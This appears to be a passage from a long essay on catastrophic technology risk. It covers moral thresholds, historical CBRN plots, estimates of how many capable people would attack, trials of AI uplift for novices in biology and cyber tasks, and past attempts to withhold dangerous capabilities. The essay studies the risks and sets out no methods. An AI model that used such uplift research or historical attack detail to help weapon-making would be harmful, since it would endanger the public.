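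In another case, there are 99 hostages, so the police lure a man in a wheelchair close to the bomb. With 100 lives at risk, they may torture the mother, which saves everyone else, including the man, who might otherwise have been injured by the blast. Cook answers that luring him is wrong because it uses him as a means to another violation. But the puzzle remains if he wanders into danger by accident. The hostages would then be lucky that he was in danger too, because without him the police would have to let them die.

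A moral threshold for technologies would have similar results. If people were allowed to weigh a technology's benefits only when it could kill fewer than a billion people, a weapon that could kill one person in eight would be under the limit with a world population of 7.9 billion and would reach it at 8 billion. A few years of births would change which moral principle applied to the same weapon.

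Anthony Ellis (1992), in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, traces the problem to the lack of a common scale. Speed limits exist to protect life, so a driver who breaks one to get a heart-attack patient to hospital can compare the risk of speeding with the risk of delay. But deontologists think murder is wrong in itself, and Ellis sees no way to weigh that kind of wrongness against a number of lives saved.

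A rule that draws the line at extinction must also specify a probability, because a ban on any chance of extinction would rule out almost everything. Extinction might seem a natural cut-off, since either some people survive or none do, but supporters of the rule would still need to explain why a risk of one in 800,000 is too high and one in a million is not. Nozick found no principled answer to a similar question about rights.

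### Vague boundaries and graded reasons

One reply is that many useful distinctions have no exact boundary. No particular number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, yet some men are clearly bald. Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, gives a moral example: amputating someone's arm is wrong if it saves one other person and permissible if it saves a billion, but for some numbers in between there seems to be no clear answer. Schoenfield argues that if moral truths are independent of how people think about them, this vagueness belongs to morality itself and doesn't come from imprecise language or ignorance. In that case, there may be no exact threshold to find.

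Ellis thinks a vague boundary is just as arbitrary as a sharp one. If murder gradually becomes permissible somewhere between 50 and 60 lives saved, someone still has to explain why the change doesn't happen between 7 and 20. Common agreement settles roughly where red becomes orange, but it can't settle moral questions, because a person must be able to judge that her whole society is wrong.

Cook is more willing to rely on common moral intuitions. He proposes a range of cases in which a person may either respect the constraint or break it. Below that range she must respect it, and above it she must break it. Similarly, it is plausible that one country could license a moderately dangerous technology and another could ban it without either doing wrong. But intuitions are probably a worse guide to one-in-800,000 chances than to murder, because hardly anyone has practice judging such small risks.

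A better reply treats rights as reasons that come in degrees. *Two Conceptions of Rights* (Brink, 2023) distinguishes rights that are final verdicts from rights that are weighty reasons. A weighty reason usually decides the matter, but stronger reasons can outweigh it. A small change in the stakes can therefore change the verdict without a new principle taking over, just as one more gram can tip a set of scales though it weighs no more than the others. The competing reasons are almost equal near the cut-off, so a mistake there matters less.

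Michael Moore, whose version of threshold deontology Alexander criticised, gives a related answer in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018). He argues that the most stringent obligation prevails both above and below the threshold, so the threshold is not an arbitrary addition to the theory.

These answers make threshold deontology more reasonable, but they give up the idea that a different principle applies past some level of harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the sliding version may give the same verdicts as a theory that judges acts by their consequences but gives extra weight to the wrongs a person commits herself. Someone who weighs expected harm could also give weight to fairness and consent, which would bring them close to Brink's position. Graded reasons may still justify forbidding B and allowing A, but only if the reasons against B are stronger.

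### Whether Bostrom needs a moral threshold

Bostrom can make his argument without a threshold. He set his bar for devastation by asking when the danger would "outweigh reasonable objections" to drastic measures, and that is a matter of degree. A technology likely to kill 14 per cent of the world's population would call for almost the same response as one likely to kill 15 per cent, the figure he chose.

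Stopping all technological development would protect humanity from future black balls, but Bostrom thinks it would itself be an existential catastrophe because humanity would stagnate forever. Someone who refused to weigh anything against survival would have to take stopping development more seriously.

His conclusions are extreme because the numbers are. If a technology will almost certainly kill three billion people within a few years, its expected harm is close to three billion deaths, and hardly any benefit could make up for that. Even the arithmetical threshold is a steep but continuous rise in risk. If each holder has a one-in-a-million chance of misusing the technology in a given year, the yearly chance of at least one misuse rises from about 1 per cent with 10,000 holders to 10 per cent with 100,000 and 63 per cent with a million.

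Bostrom's argument therefore does not settle whether technology B is too dangerous to release. It covers technologies that make devastation extremely likely under present conditions, and B has only about a one-in-800 chance of killing anyone in a thousand years. A moral threshold would matter most in cases like B, where the chance of catastrophe is small and the benefits could be large. But its supporters also have the most trouble in these cases saying how small a chance is acceptable.

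### Lines fixed in advance

A policy threshold can be partly arbitrary and still be reasonable. Ellis suggests treating some moral rules more like laws. Legislators can use a law's purpose to find a reasonable range and then pick an arbitrary point within it. An alcohol limit for drivers has to be low enough to save lives and high enough that a spoonful of cough medicine doesn't make someone a criminal. Several limits would meet both conditions, and choosing one of them is better than having no limit.

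The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has looked for ways to defend an absolute ban on torture. According to Opinio Juris' *Is Torture Always Wrong?* (2011), one way is to treat the ban like the rules of a game, which players don't reconsider whenever breaking them would help. In *Professor Waldron Goes to Washington*, Mendus (2012) objects that Waldron's arguments either depend on religious belief or support only rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow the rules that have the best results. That is a serious objection to a moral absolute, but good results are enough to justify a policy threshold for releasing technology.

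A fixed threshold can help people resist pressure. Bostrom imagines that the scientists building the first atomic bomb had found a 1 per cent chance that it would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, and that they needed ten more years to be sure. He thinks they might have gone ahead anyway because they feared Germany would get the bomb first. A threshold set before the war might not have stopped them, but they would at least have had to admit they were crossing it.

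People also tend to believe that their own case is the exception. *Heaven*, a UCLA Law Review essay about absolute wrongs, describes a common argument from people who accept that torture could be justified in theory but oppose it in practice. An interrogator can't be certain that there is a bomb, that the prisoner planted it, or that torture will make him tell the truth, and no one can be sure that officials would torture only in such rare cases. Likewise, a scientist who wants to publish a dangerous recipe may be confident about its benefits but unable to guarantee that others won't cite her decision to justify worse ones.

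Standards can erode through a series of small exceptions. Suppose regulators approve one technology, and each later applicant asks them to accept a risk 10 per cent higher than the last. No single request looks unreasonable, but after regulators grant 25 of them, the accepted risk is nearly eleven times the original. A fixed limit or a fixed baseline prevents this because regulators then compare every request with the same standard, not with the last approval.

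### Wrong verdicts near the line

The main drawback of a fixed line is that it misclassifies some projects. For example, 100 projects might be slightly too dangerous to be legal. If allowed, 98 would each save 1,000 lives, and two would each kill a million people. Banning all 100 would sacrifice 98,000 lives that perfect judges could have saved by approving only the good projects.

Real judges make mistakes. If they approved every good project but missed 10 per cent of dangerous ones, they would cause 200,000 expected deaths, and the ban would be better. Judging each case would be better if they missed only 2 per cent, which would cause 40,000. The two policies are equally good when judges miss about one dangerous project in twenty. The argument for a fixed line is therefore strongest where a mistake would do enormous harm and judges are unreliable or under pressure.

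A limit can also lead to mistakes about technologies that fall within it. Developers may design products to stay just inside the limit, and officials may treat anything inside it as safe. Lowering the limit leaves a safety margin but rules out a greater number of useful projects. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts this tradeoff and recommends deliberately conservative limits because estimates of risk are so uncertain.

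Thresholds do less damage when crossing one doesn't always lead to a ban. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026), which is about the welfare of AI systems, recommends using thresholds to decide when an organisation must act and a sliding scale to decide how much weight to give the concern. Regulators of dangerous technologies could similarly require outside review at one level, supervised access at a higher one and a ban only at the top. Wrongly judging that a useful project had crossed a lower threshold would then delay the project instead of ending it.

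A limit can also become outdated as defences improve. Legislators could set dates for reviewing it, so that new evidence could change it without every applicant reopening the argument.

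## How many people would use a catastrophic weapon

Setting a limit on the risk of catastrophe requires some idea of how many people would cause one if they could. The argument from one destructive user depends on the same quantity. Sotos called it *P*, the chance that someone who holds a civilization-ending technology uses it in a given year, and had no data for it. Some evidence exists, but much of it concerns people who wanted to kill but lacked the skill, or who had the skill but wanted something else. *P* covers only the wish to use the technology and the willingness to act on it, since skill affects how many people hold the technology.

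### Three attempts

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo came closest to combining a wish for mass killing with the means. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that his followers would survive a coming world war, and he seems at times to have wanted to bring it about. The sect was rich, had thousands of members and recruited young scientists. Between 1990 and 1995 it repeatedly released what it hoped were deadly germs or toxins around Tokyo, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. In one case it had spread a harmless strain.

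Aum had more success with chemical weapons. In June 1994 its members released the nerve gas sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. The police at first suspected a local man. The sect had also built a factory to produce sarin by the ton, but accidents kept it from working properly. In March 1995, expecting a police raid, members hurriedly made a small, impure batch and released it on the Tokyo subway. The attack killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, though poor workmanship limited the deaths. The police arrested Aum's leaders only after this second attack.

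Al-Qaeda started later and made less progress. In a 1999 memo, its second-in-command, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. He recruited a Pakistani microbiologist and then a Malaysian with a biology degree. The Malaysian worked for some months in a laboratory in Afghanistan, until the American invasion in late 2001 ended the work, and Malaysian police arrested him when he went home. Al-Qaeda had also tried to buy uranium in Sudan in the 1990s, apparently from swindlers. There is no good evidence that it ever had a working biological or nuclear weapon.

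The person behind the American anthrax letters of 2001 had the skill that both groups lacked. The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory for decades and who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. Whoever sent the letters probably could have killed many more people, but some of the letters told the reader to take penicillin, which suggests that the sender was not trying to cause as many deaths as possible.

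These cases are the best known of several hundred. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, take counts from a database of plots by non-state groups and individuals, leaving out vague schemes and plots meant only as threats. ("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

| Type of weapon | Plots | Plots in which the attackers used the weapon | Plots with 100 or more casualties |
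|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 | 214 | 11 |
| Biological | 89 | 23 | 0 |
| Radiological | 42 | 3 | 0 |

The database begins in 1990, so it leaves out a 1984 attack by a sect in Oregon, which made 751 people ill with salmonella to keep them from voting in a local election but killed no one.

None of the 23 biological attacks in the table caused 100 casualties, but 23 attacks are too few to rule out a substantial risk. If each had had a 12 per cent chance of causing that many, there would have been about a one-in-twenty chance that none did. The table does suggest that most people who plan a biological attack never carry it out, and that those who do seldom hurt many people.

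### Killing many people and ending civilization

Most of these attackers wanted some people to survive. In 2002 al-Qaeda's spokesman claimed a right to kill four million Americans, about one three-hundredth of the 1.2 billion deaths that Bostrom counts as the devastation of civilization. Al-Qaeda wanted a world of living Muslims under its own kind of rule, and Aum expected its members to be left in control of the world. A group fighting for a nation, faith or class usually needs it to outlast the war.

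Some people want everyone dead. The philosopher Émile Torres calls them omnicidal agents and finds them among apocalyptic believers, radical environmentalists, school shooters and people who think that only the end of life can end suffering. Eric Harris, one of the two Columbine killers, wrote in his journal that nobody should survive. In 1972 two college students in Chicago planned to wipe out humanity with germs and repopulate the world with a chosen few. They later narrowed the plan to the Chicago area, and it collapsed when some of their recruits went to the police. In May 2025 a man who thought it wrong to bring people into existence without their consent set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The bomb killed him and injured four other people.

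None of them came near their goal. The Chicago students were the only ones who tried to get a weapon that could spread by itself, and even they wanted some survivors. A wish in a diary is weak evidence of what its author would do. Harris had guns and homemade bombs, but nobody can know whether he would have released a plague if he had one.

An attacker could end civilization without meaning to. Someone who released a contagious germ to punish one country might not foresee, or not care, that it would spread to others. *P* should therefore include reckless people as well as omnicidal ones, and the reckless are probably more numerous.

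### Murderers who mean to die

Anyone who starts a pandemic risks dying in it, so people who combine mass murder with suicide are a natural comparison. The FBI counted 160 attacks by active shooters in the United States from 2000 to 2013, and in 64 of them the attacker committed suicide. That is between four and five such attackers a year in a population of about 300 million, or roughly one person in 65 million each year.

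Airline pilots are a closer comparison, because each has the means to kill a planeload of people. In 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountainside, killing himself and 149 others. Investigators have blamed a pilot's deliberate act for about five airliner crashes since 1994, though some of these findings are disputed. If there were on average 200,000 airline pilots over those thirty years, about one pilot in 1.2 million deliberately crashed an airliner each year.

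The pilots' rate is more than fifty times the shooters', even though airlines screen pilots. There have been too few crashes for a precise estimate, but one plausible reason for the gap is that a pilot in despair already has the means to kill many people and doesn't need to plan, buy anything or find an accomplice. If so, the rate of attacks among people without such a weapon will understate how many of them would attack if they had one. Screening also misses some people, such as the Germanwings co-pilot, who had hidden from his employer that doctors had declared him unfit to work.

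Neither rate estimates *P*. A pilot who crashes an airliner may mainly want to die and hardly think about the passengers, and such a person has no reason to choose a slow and difficult method such as a plague. Killing everyone on earth also requires much wider hatred or indifference than killing everyone on a plane.

### What the record leaves out

Very few people have ever controlled a weapon that could devastate civilization, and most of them were heads of government with a great deal to lose. The record therefore consists almost entirely of people who did not have such a weapon. Some of them would have used one and others would have drawn back at the last moment, but the record does not show which.

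Failed plots are also ambiguous evidence about *P*. Aum's members released what they had, so their biological attacks failed for lack of skill rather than lack of will. The 66 biological plots in which nobody used a weapon are harder to interpret. Some of the plotters were caught, some gave up because the work was too hard, and some presumably lost the will. Only the last group suggests that *P* is low. If the others were serious, easier technology would turn many of their plots into attacks.

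Amodei thinks scientists, who have the relevant skill, are unusually unlikely to want a plague, but people can form the motive after their training. Most of Aum's scientists joined in search of enlightenment and became killers later, under Asahara's influence. The physician Céline Gounder reports that in September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its chatbot Claude for research that could have supported weapons (Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*). Much dangerous biology has peaceful uses, so a scientist's research topic is poor evidence of their intent.

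Researchers also disagree about which people to count. Sandberg and a colleague argued in 2020 that disgruntled students and amateur biologists together make up the largest part of the danger because there are so many of them, even though each is a small threat. Montague, in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, replies that such people can't cause a global catastrophe at all. He argues that only a new germ could be that dangerous, that nobody can predict from a new germ's design how it would spread among real people, and that finding out would take a large, well-funded programme. On this view, only a deliberate and wealthy attacker matters, and intelligence agencies have a good chance of noticing one.

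If Montague is right, the number of holders falls from tens of thousands to perhaps a few dozen governments and organisations, and *P* for a lone amateur hardly matters. But he concedes that smallpox is an exception to his rule that engineered threats are new, and he relies on vaccines and experience to contain it. His argument also concerns global catastrophes, so it is less reassuring about an epidemic that kills a million people.

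### Whether AI gives beginners the skill

Since 2025, several research teams have run trials of "uplift", the improvement in what people can do when they have AI as well as the internet. The best laboratory evidence comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus but use harmless materials. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of the time with their safety filters switched off.

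Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference well within chance. People with AI got further on most of the intermediate steps. In an analysis that pooled all the tasks, their estimated chance of success on a typical task was about 1.4 times that of people without AI, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62.

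This is weaker evidence against uplift than the headline figures suggest. Far fewer people succeeded than Hong and colleagues had expected, so the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the conversations and notebooks from one of the tasks. The original analysis had suggested that 56 people with AI had the right plan and that most of them then failed to carry it out in the lab. The re-examination found that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, and that the others often had unworkable plans because the AI had advised them badly. Twelve of the 29 (41 per cent) succeeded. Models released in 2026 do not make the same mistakes.

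The cause of the failures matters for an old argument about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people get from practice and can't easily learn from text. Better AI advice could help a good deal if bad advice caused many of the failures, but would change little if poor practical skills caused most of them. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard.

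The uplift is already large for work done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 beginners difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when beginners used them. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) notes that by early 2025 one OpenAI model had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The laboratory trial showed that answering such questions is different from getting an experiment to work.

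Other trials ask beginners to write a plan of attack, which experts then grade. In the largest, Gupta and colleagues had 527 people without expert training plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without a then-unreleased Amazon model. They counted an improvement only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised one. Only the radiological plans met that standard, and they no longer did after Amazon changed the model. The biological plans gave the least cause for concern. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much smaller trial, limited to one germ, that compared the company's model with a Chinese rival, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither gave beginners material help, but the sample was small and included one extreme result,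 so the trial can't rule out a meaningful effect.

Results for cyberattacks are similarly mixed. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, asked 157 people to carry out three complete attacks on test systems and gave half of them access to AI. Nearly everyone failed the two harder attacks. On the easiest, AI raised the success rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical experience, but most of the study's estimates could have been due to chance. The models dated from 2025 and often refused to help. Since then, the danger has grown that a model may carry out an attack by itself, with very little input from the person who starts it, and the study's design can't measure this.

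All these trials leave out large parts of a real attack. The laboratory volunteers had a working laboratory and materials, and did each step separately. The planners never tried to carry out their plans. Eight weeks is also short compared with the years that someone with a grudge might spend. No laboratory trial of this size has tested people with some training, who may be the first to become dangerous with AI's help.

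The trials also do not measure motive. The volunteers were paid to take part, and presumably none of them wanted to hurt anyone. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a small pilot trial, says that it is probably impossible to recruit a representative group of participants. Even a perfect trial would show only how many people could make a weapon, and would not reduce the uncertainty about *P*.

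### Motives that can change

*P* may also depend on how societies treat people. In his 2025 article, Ćirković calls radicalisation by totalitarianism the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye is a young astrophysicist who watches Red Guards beat her father to death. Years later, having come to despise humanity, she invites aliens to invade the earth. In Ćirković's account, some people absorb a totalitarian movement's contempt for life, while others, like Ye, suffer under the movement and give up on humanity.

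He wants governments to resist totalitarianism and to fund research on deradicalization, or drawing people out of violent beliefs. He suspects that people who turned against humanity because they hated a tyranny may be easier to win back, since their hatred began as a moral response. He also warns of a vicious circle in which surveillance meant to catch the residual becomes oppressive and so enlarges it. The freedom tags in Bostrom's panopticon could have this effect.

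Ćirković gives no figures, and his main illustration is fictional. The real cases only partly fit his theory. Aum grew up in a democracy, but Asahara ran it like a small dictatorship, and Ćirković's definition of totalitarianism may be broad enough to cover that. The Chicago students, Harris and the Palm Springs bomber were all Americans, so resisting totalitarian regimes abroad would not have stopped them.

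His more general claim, that people move in and out of the residual, has better support. Aum's scientists moved into it over several years, and the recruits in Chicago moved out when they understood the plan. Deradicalization seems most promising for groups like these, whose members have doubts and somewhere else to go. A lone man who wants to kill others and die himself has no group to leave, and ordinary suicide prevention might do more to stop him. Either approach would lower *P* without restricting any technology, but nobody has measured by how much.

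### The range the evidence allows

The record so far puts a rough upper limit on how likely someone who could make a dangerous virus is to try to start a pandemic. Suppose that an average of 60,000 people had this ability over the past 25 years. None of them is known to have tried in those 1.5 million person-years. If each person's yearly chance of trying had been above one in 500,000, the probability of seeing no attempts would have been less than 5 per cent. At one in a million, it would have been 22 per cent, and at one in a billion, almost 100 per cent. The record therefore favours one in a billion over one in a million, but not by enough to exclude the higher figure.

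Forecasts fall in between. Righetti's central estimates imply about one attack a year for every 12 million capable people. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and specialists how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After they saw the results of the laboratory trial, their median answer was 0.2 per cent. If half of that risk is deliberate, and Righetti is right about how many people are capable and how often attacks succeed, the median forecast implies about one attack a year for every 18 million capable people. The similarity between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because before the trial a quarter of the forecasters had put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter at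 1 per cent or more.

These forecasts concern a terrible epidemic, and the chance that someone would knowingly end civilization should be lower. If a hundred people had seriously tried to kill most of humanity in the past fifty years, which is far more than the known cases, the rate among four billion adults would be one in two billion a year. But hardly any of those adults had the means, and the pilots suggest that the rate would rise if they did.

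For a weapon that could end civilization, the evidence is consistent with a *P* from about one in a million to one in a billion, or even less. The lower half of that range seems more likely, because most mass killers have wanted someone to survive. But the range is as wide as the one Sotos started with, so it does little to narrow his estimates of how long civilization would last. The uncertainty matters less if nearly everyone could use the weapon, since even a *P* of one in a billion would mean about four attempts a year among four billion adults.

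New laboratory trials with current models would narrow the estimate of how many people could attack. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected about 7 per cent of beginners with AI to complete the core tasks in 2026. They said they would roughly double their estimate of the risk of an outbreak if a trial showed that AI raised success fivefold. Such trials would be easier to compare if researchers specified the kind of attacker each one was meant to represent. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes describing attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time.

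That list doesn't include motive, which researchers would have to study separately. They could read the writings of mass murderers and count how many wanted everyone dead, and how many of those took any step towards it. Suppliers of synthetic DNA and AI companies could pool records of the requests they refused and what investigators later learned about the people making them. Armies and high-security laboratories already remove staff they consider unreliable, and their files might show how often someone with access to a dangerous weapon or pathogen came close to using it.

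## Whether dangerous capabilities can be withheld

It may seem safest for nobody to have a catastrophic weapon, because nobody knows how many people would use one. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued for a broad version of this idea in *Wired* magazine. He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and intelligent robots because all three might produce things that, unlike guns, copy themselves as a plague does. He called for "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and even some kinds of knowledge.

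Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, agreed that the dangers were real but thought people would never give up the technologies behind them, which also promise cures and cleaner industry. He also thought giving them up would be unwise, because a country that stopped all work on smallpox and Ebola couldn't develop vaccines to protect itself from an enemy that cheated, and new diseases also arise naturally. Hughes preferred international regulation with inspectors and penalties, though he admitted that powerful states had seldom accepted either.

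These are strong objections to giving up a whole field, but much weaker ones to giving up a single product of it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had alarmed Joy, recommended "fine-grained relinquishment", such as a promise not to build tiny machines that can copy themselves in the wild. Most real attempts at restraint have been similarly narrow, and their results vary widely.

### Bombs that need rare materials

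In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, five states keep their weapons for the time being and all the other members promise not to acquire any. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them around 1990.

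Secrecy has done little to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published sources. Within three years they had a credible design, but no plutonium. Sandberg notes in *Differential Technology Development* that governments could not keep the general secrets of the bomb but could restrict materials and key components. He thinks political pressure has mattered more than law. The United States, for example, pushed Taiwan and South Korea to abandon their programmes while offering them protection.

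Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has imposed heavy burdens. Honest states submit to inspections, and states suspected of cheating face sanctions or military attack. Fear of hidden weapons was one of the stated reasons for the invasion of Iraq in 2003, although Iraq turned out to have no active nuclear programme. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's uranium enrichment plants.

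### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention banned weapons that are much easier to hide. The United States had already ended its germ weapons programme in 1969, and most countries eventually joined the treaty, including the Soviet Union, which secretly expanded its programme. Tens of thousands of people worked for the Soviet programme, many in an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia's president admitted the violation in 1992.

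The Soviet Union, one of the sponsors of the Biological Weapons Convention, broke it on an enormous scale for nearly twenty years, and outsiders couldn't be sure it was doing so. The treaty still has no inspectors. Negotiators tried to add inspections in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly to protect the secrets of its biotechnology companies and defence laboratories.

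The treaty puts little burden on honest states, since they may still make vaccines, but the burden is light partly because nobody checks compliance. Sandberg thinks the taboo against germ weapons still keeps the number of programmes down. He may be right, but the Soviet case shows that a count of known programmes is weak evidence.

### The encryption controls

Encryption scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and generally let companies export only weak versions, often with 40-bit keys. Officials worried that foreign governments and criminals could otherwise hide their messages.

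A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, so a computer that tries a million a second needs at most 13 days to find the right one. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key would take the same computer about ten trillion trillion years. In 1995 a French student used idle computers to break a message protected by the export version of the Netscape web browser in eight days.

American companies mostly obeyed, but the controls could not keep strong encryption inside the country. Phil Zimmermann had released PGP, a free encryption program, in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. His supporters also printed the code as a book, which they could export legally, and people overseas scanned it into their computers. The government dropped most of the controls in 2000.

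By then, shops and banks needed strong encryption to do business online. The restriction also left flaws behind. In 2015, fifteen years after the law stopped requiring export-grade keys, researchers found that an attacker could trick many websites and browsers into using them. The controls probably did give intelligence agencies some years of easier eavesdropping, but they mainly restricted law-abiding companies and their customers, while anyone with a reason to hide could download PGP.

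### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments give a germ new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. In 2011 two teams announced that they had made a deadly bird flu transmissible between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Leading flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In October 2014 the American government stopped paying for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. This funding pause affected 21 projects at first, but officials later exempted about half of them. It ended in December 2017, when a review panel took over.

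The restrictions then returned in a stricter form. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) issued a policy that forbids federal funding for work that could seriously harm society and is likely to have any of seven results, such as helping a germ spread, evade vaccines or infect new species. The policy replaces those from 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. Institutions that break it can lose federal funding for biology for up to five years.

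The policy has large gaps. It doesn't ban privately funded work, which would require new legislation, and it places few restrictions on research done purely on computers. When the United States restricted federal money for embryonic stem cell research, Sandberg writes, private funding continued, and some states paid for the work themselves to keep scientists from leaving.

The policy is also unclear about what it forbids. It opens by stating that some research should not happen "in any circumstance", but a footnote adds that officials should weigh the benefit of new vaccines and treatments against the possible harm. Officials must therefore still judge each case, even though the ban looks absolute. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control of such research, thinks the policy could be either too loose or too strict, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article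 on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网.

The drawbacks are already visible. The same article reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) confirms that suspended work must wait until agencies issue guidance and set up their reviews. Specialists quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) fear that the rules will leave the country less prepared for the next outbreak. Nobody can point to an outbreak that either pause prevented, though a successful pause would leave no such evidence.

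### Mirror life

Scientists have condemned mirror life before anyone has built it. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Its molecules would fit one another, so it should work as an ordinary bacterium does, but they would not fit the molecules of other living things.

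*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) confirms that nobody has made a mirror organism. One could not evolve from existing life either, because evolution proceeds by small steps and every molecule would have to flip to its mirror image at once.

Mirror bacteria could be dangerous because their molecules would not fit those of ordinary life. Immune systems recognise and destroy bacteria with molecules that must fit parts of the bacteria. Most antibiotics and the viruses that infect bacteria also depend on such a fit. A mirror bacterium might therefore multiply in people, crops, wild animals and soil with few of the usual checks on its growth. WHO expects only a few existing antibiotics to work (*Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life*, 2026). People might develop new drugs and vaccines for themselves, but protecting every other species would probably be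 impossible.

A mirror bacterium couldn't digest most ordinary food, but it might still survive on nutrients that have no handedness. Ireland (2026) explains in *Danger in the mirror* that some microbes live on simple substances such as carbon dioxide, and that others could probably find enough fatty acids and fermentation products inside animals and plants.

#### Careful people could cause the disaster

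Until recently, respectable scientists wanted to build mirror cells. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave a team several million dollars to "design, construct and safely deploy" them, and Chinese and European agencies funded related work. Mirror molecules are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and mirror bacteria could in theory manufacture them cheaply.

Mirror bacteria could escape by accident and cause a disaster even if Sotos's *P*, the chance that a holder deliberately ends civilization, were zero. In 1978 a photographer in Birmingham died of smallpox, almost certainly caught from a laboratory in the same building, and in 2004 the SARS virus escaped from a laboratory in Beijing and infected nine people. If twenty laboratories kept mirror bacteria and each had a one-in-500 chance of an escape every year, the chance of at least one escape in twenty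 years would be about 55 per cent. Doctors contained the smallpox and SARS outbreaks by isolating patients and their contacts, which would not work for a bacterium that was also growing in the soil.

Scientists could try to build a safeguard into mirror life, such as dependence on a nutrient found only in the laboratory. But a mutation might remove that dependence, or another team might build a version without it. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, warn that containment may become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They conclude that prevention has to cover every possible builder, including friendly ones.

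In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* asked their colleagues not to create mirror organisms, "even those with engineered biocontainment measures", unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Some of the 38 had once hoped to build mirror life.

People would lose little by giving up mirror life. WHO sees few likely benefits beyond satisfying curiosity, and thinks chemists could make enough mirror molecules for medicine without living mirror cells. Gardiner's precautionary principle applies when people care little about what they could gain by taking a risk, so it fits mirror life unusually well.

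#### How good the evidence is

The case against mirror life is theoretical because no mirror bacterium exists to test. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the 300-page report behind the warning. The UK Government has described creating mirror life as "extremely difficult if even possible".

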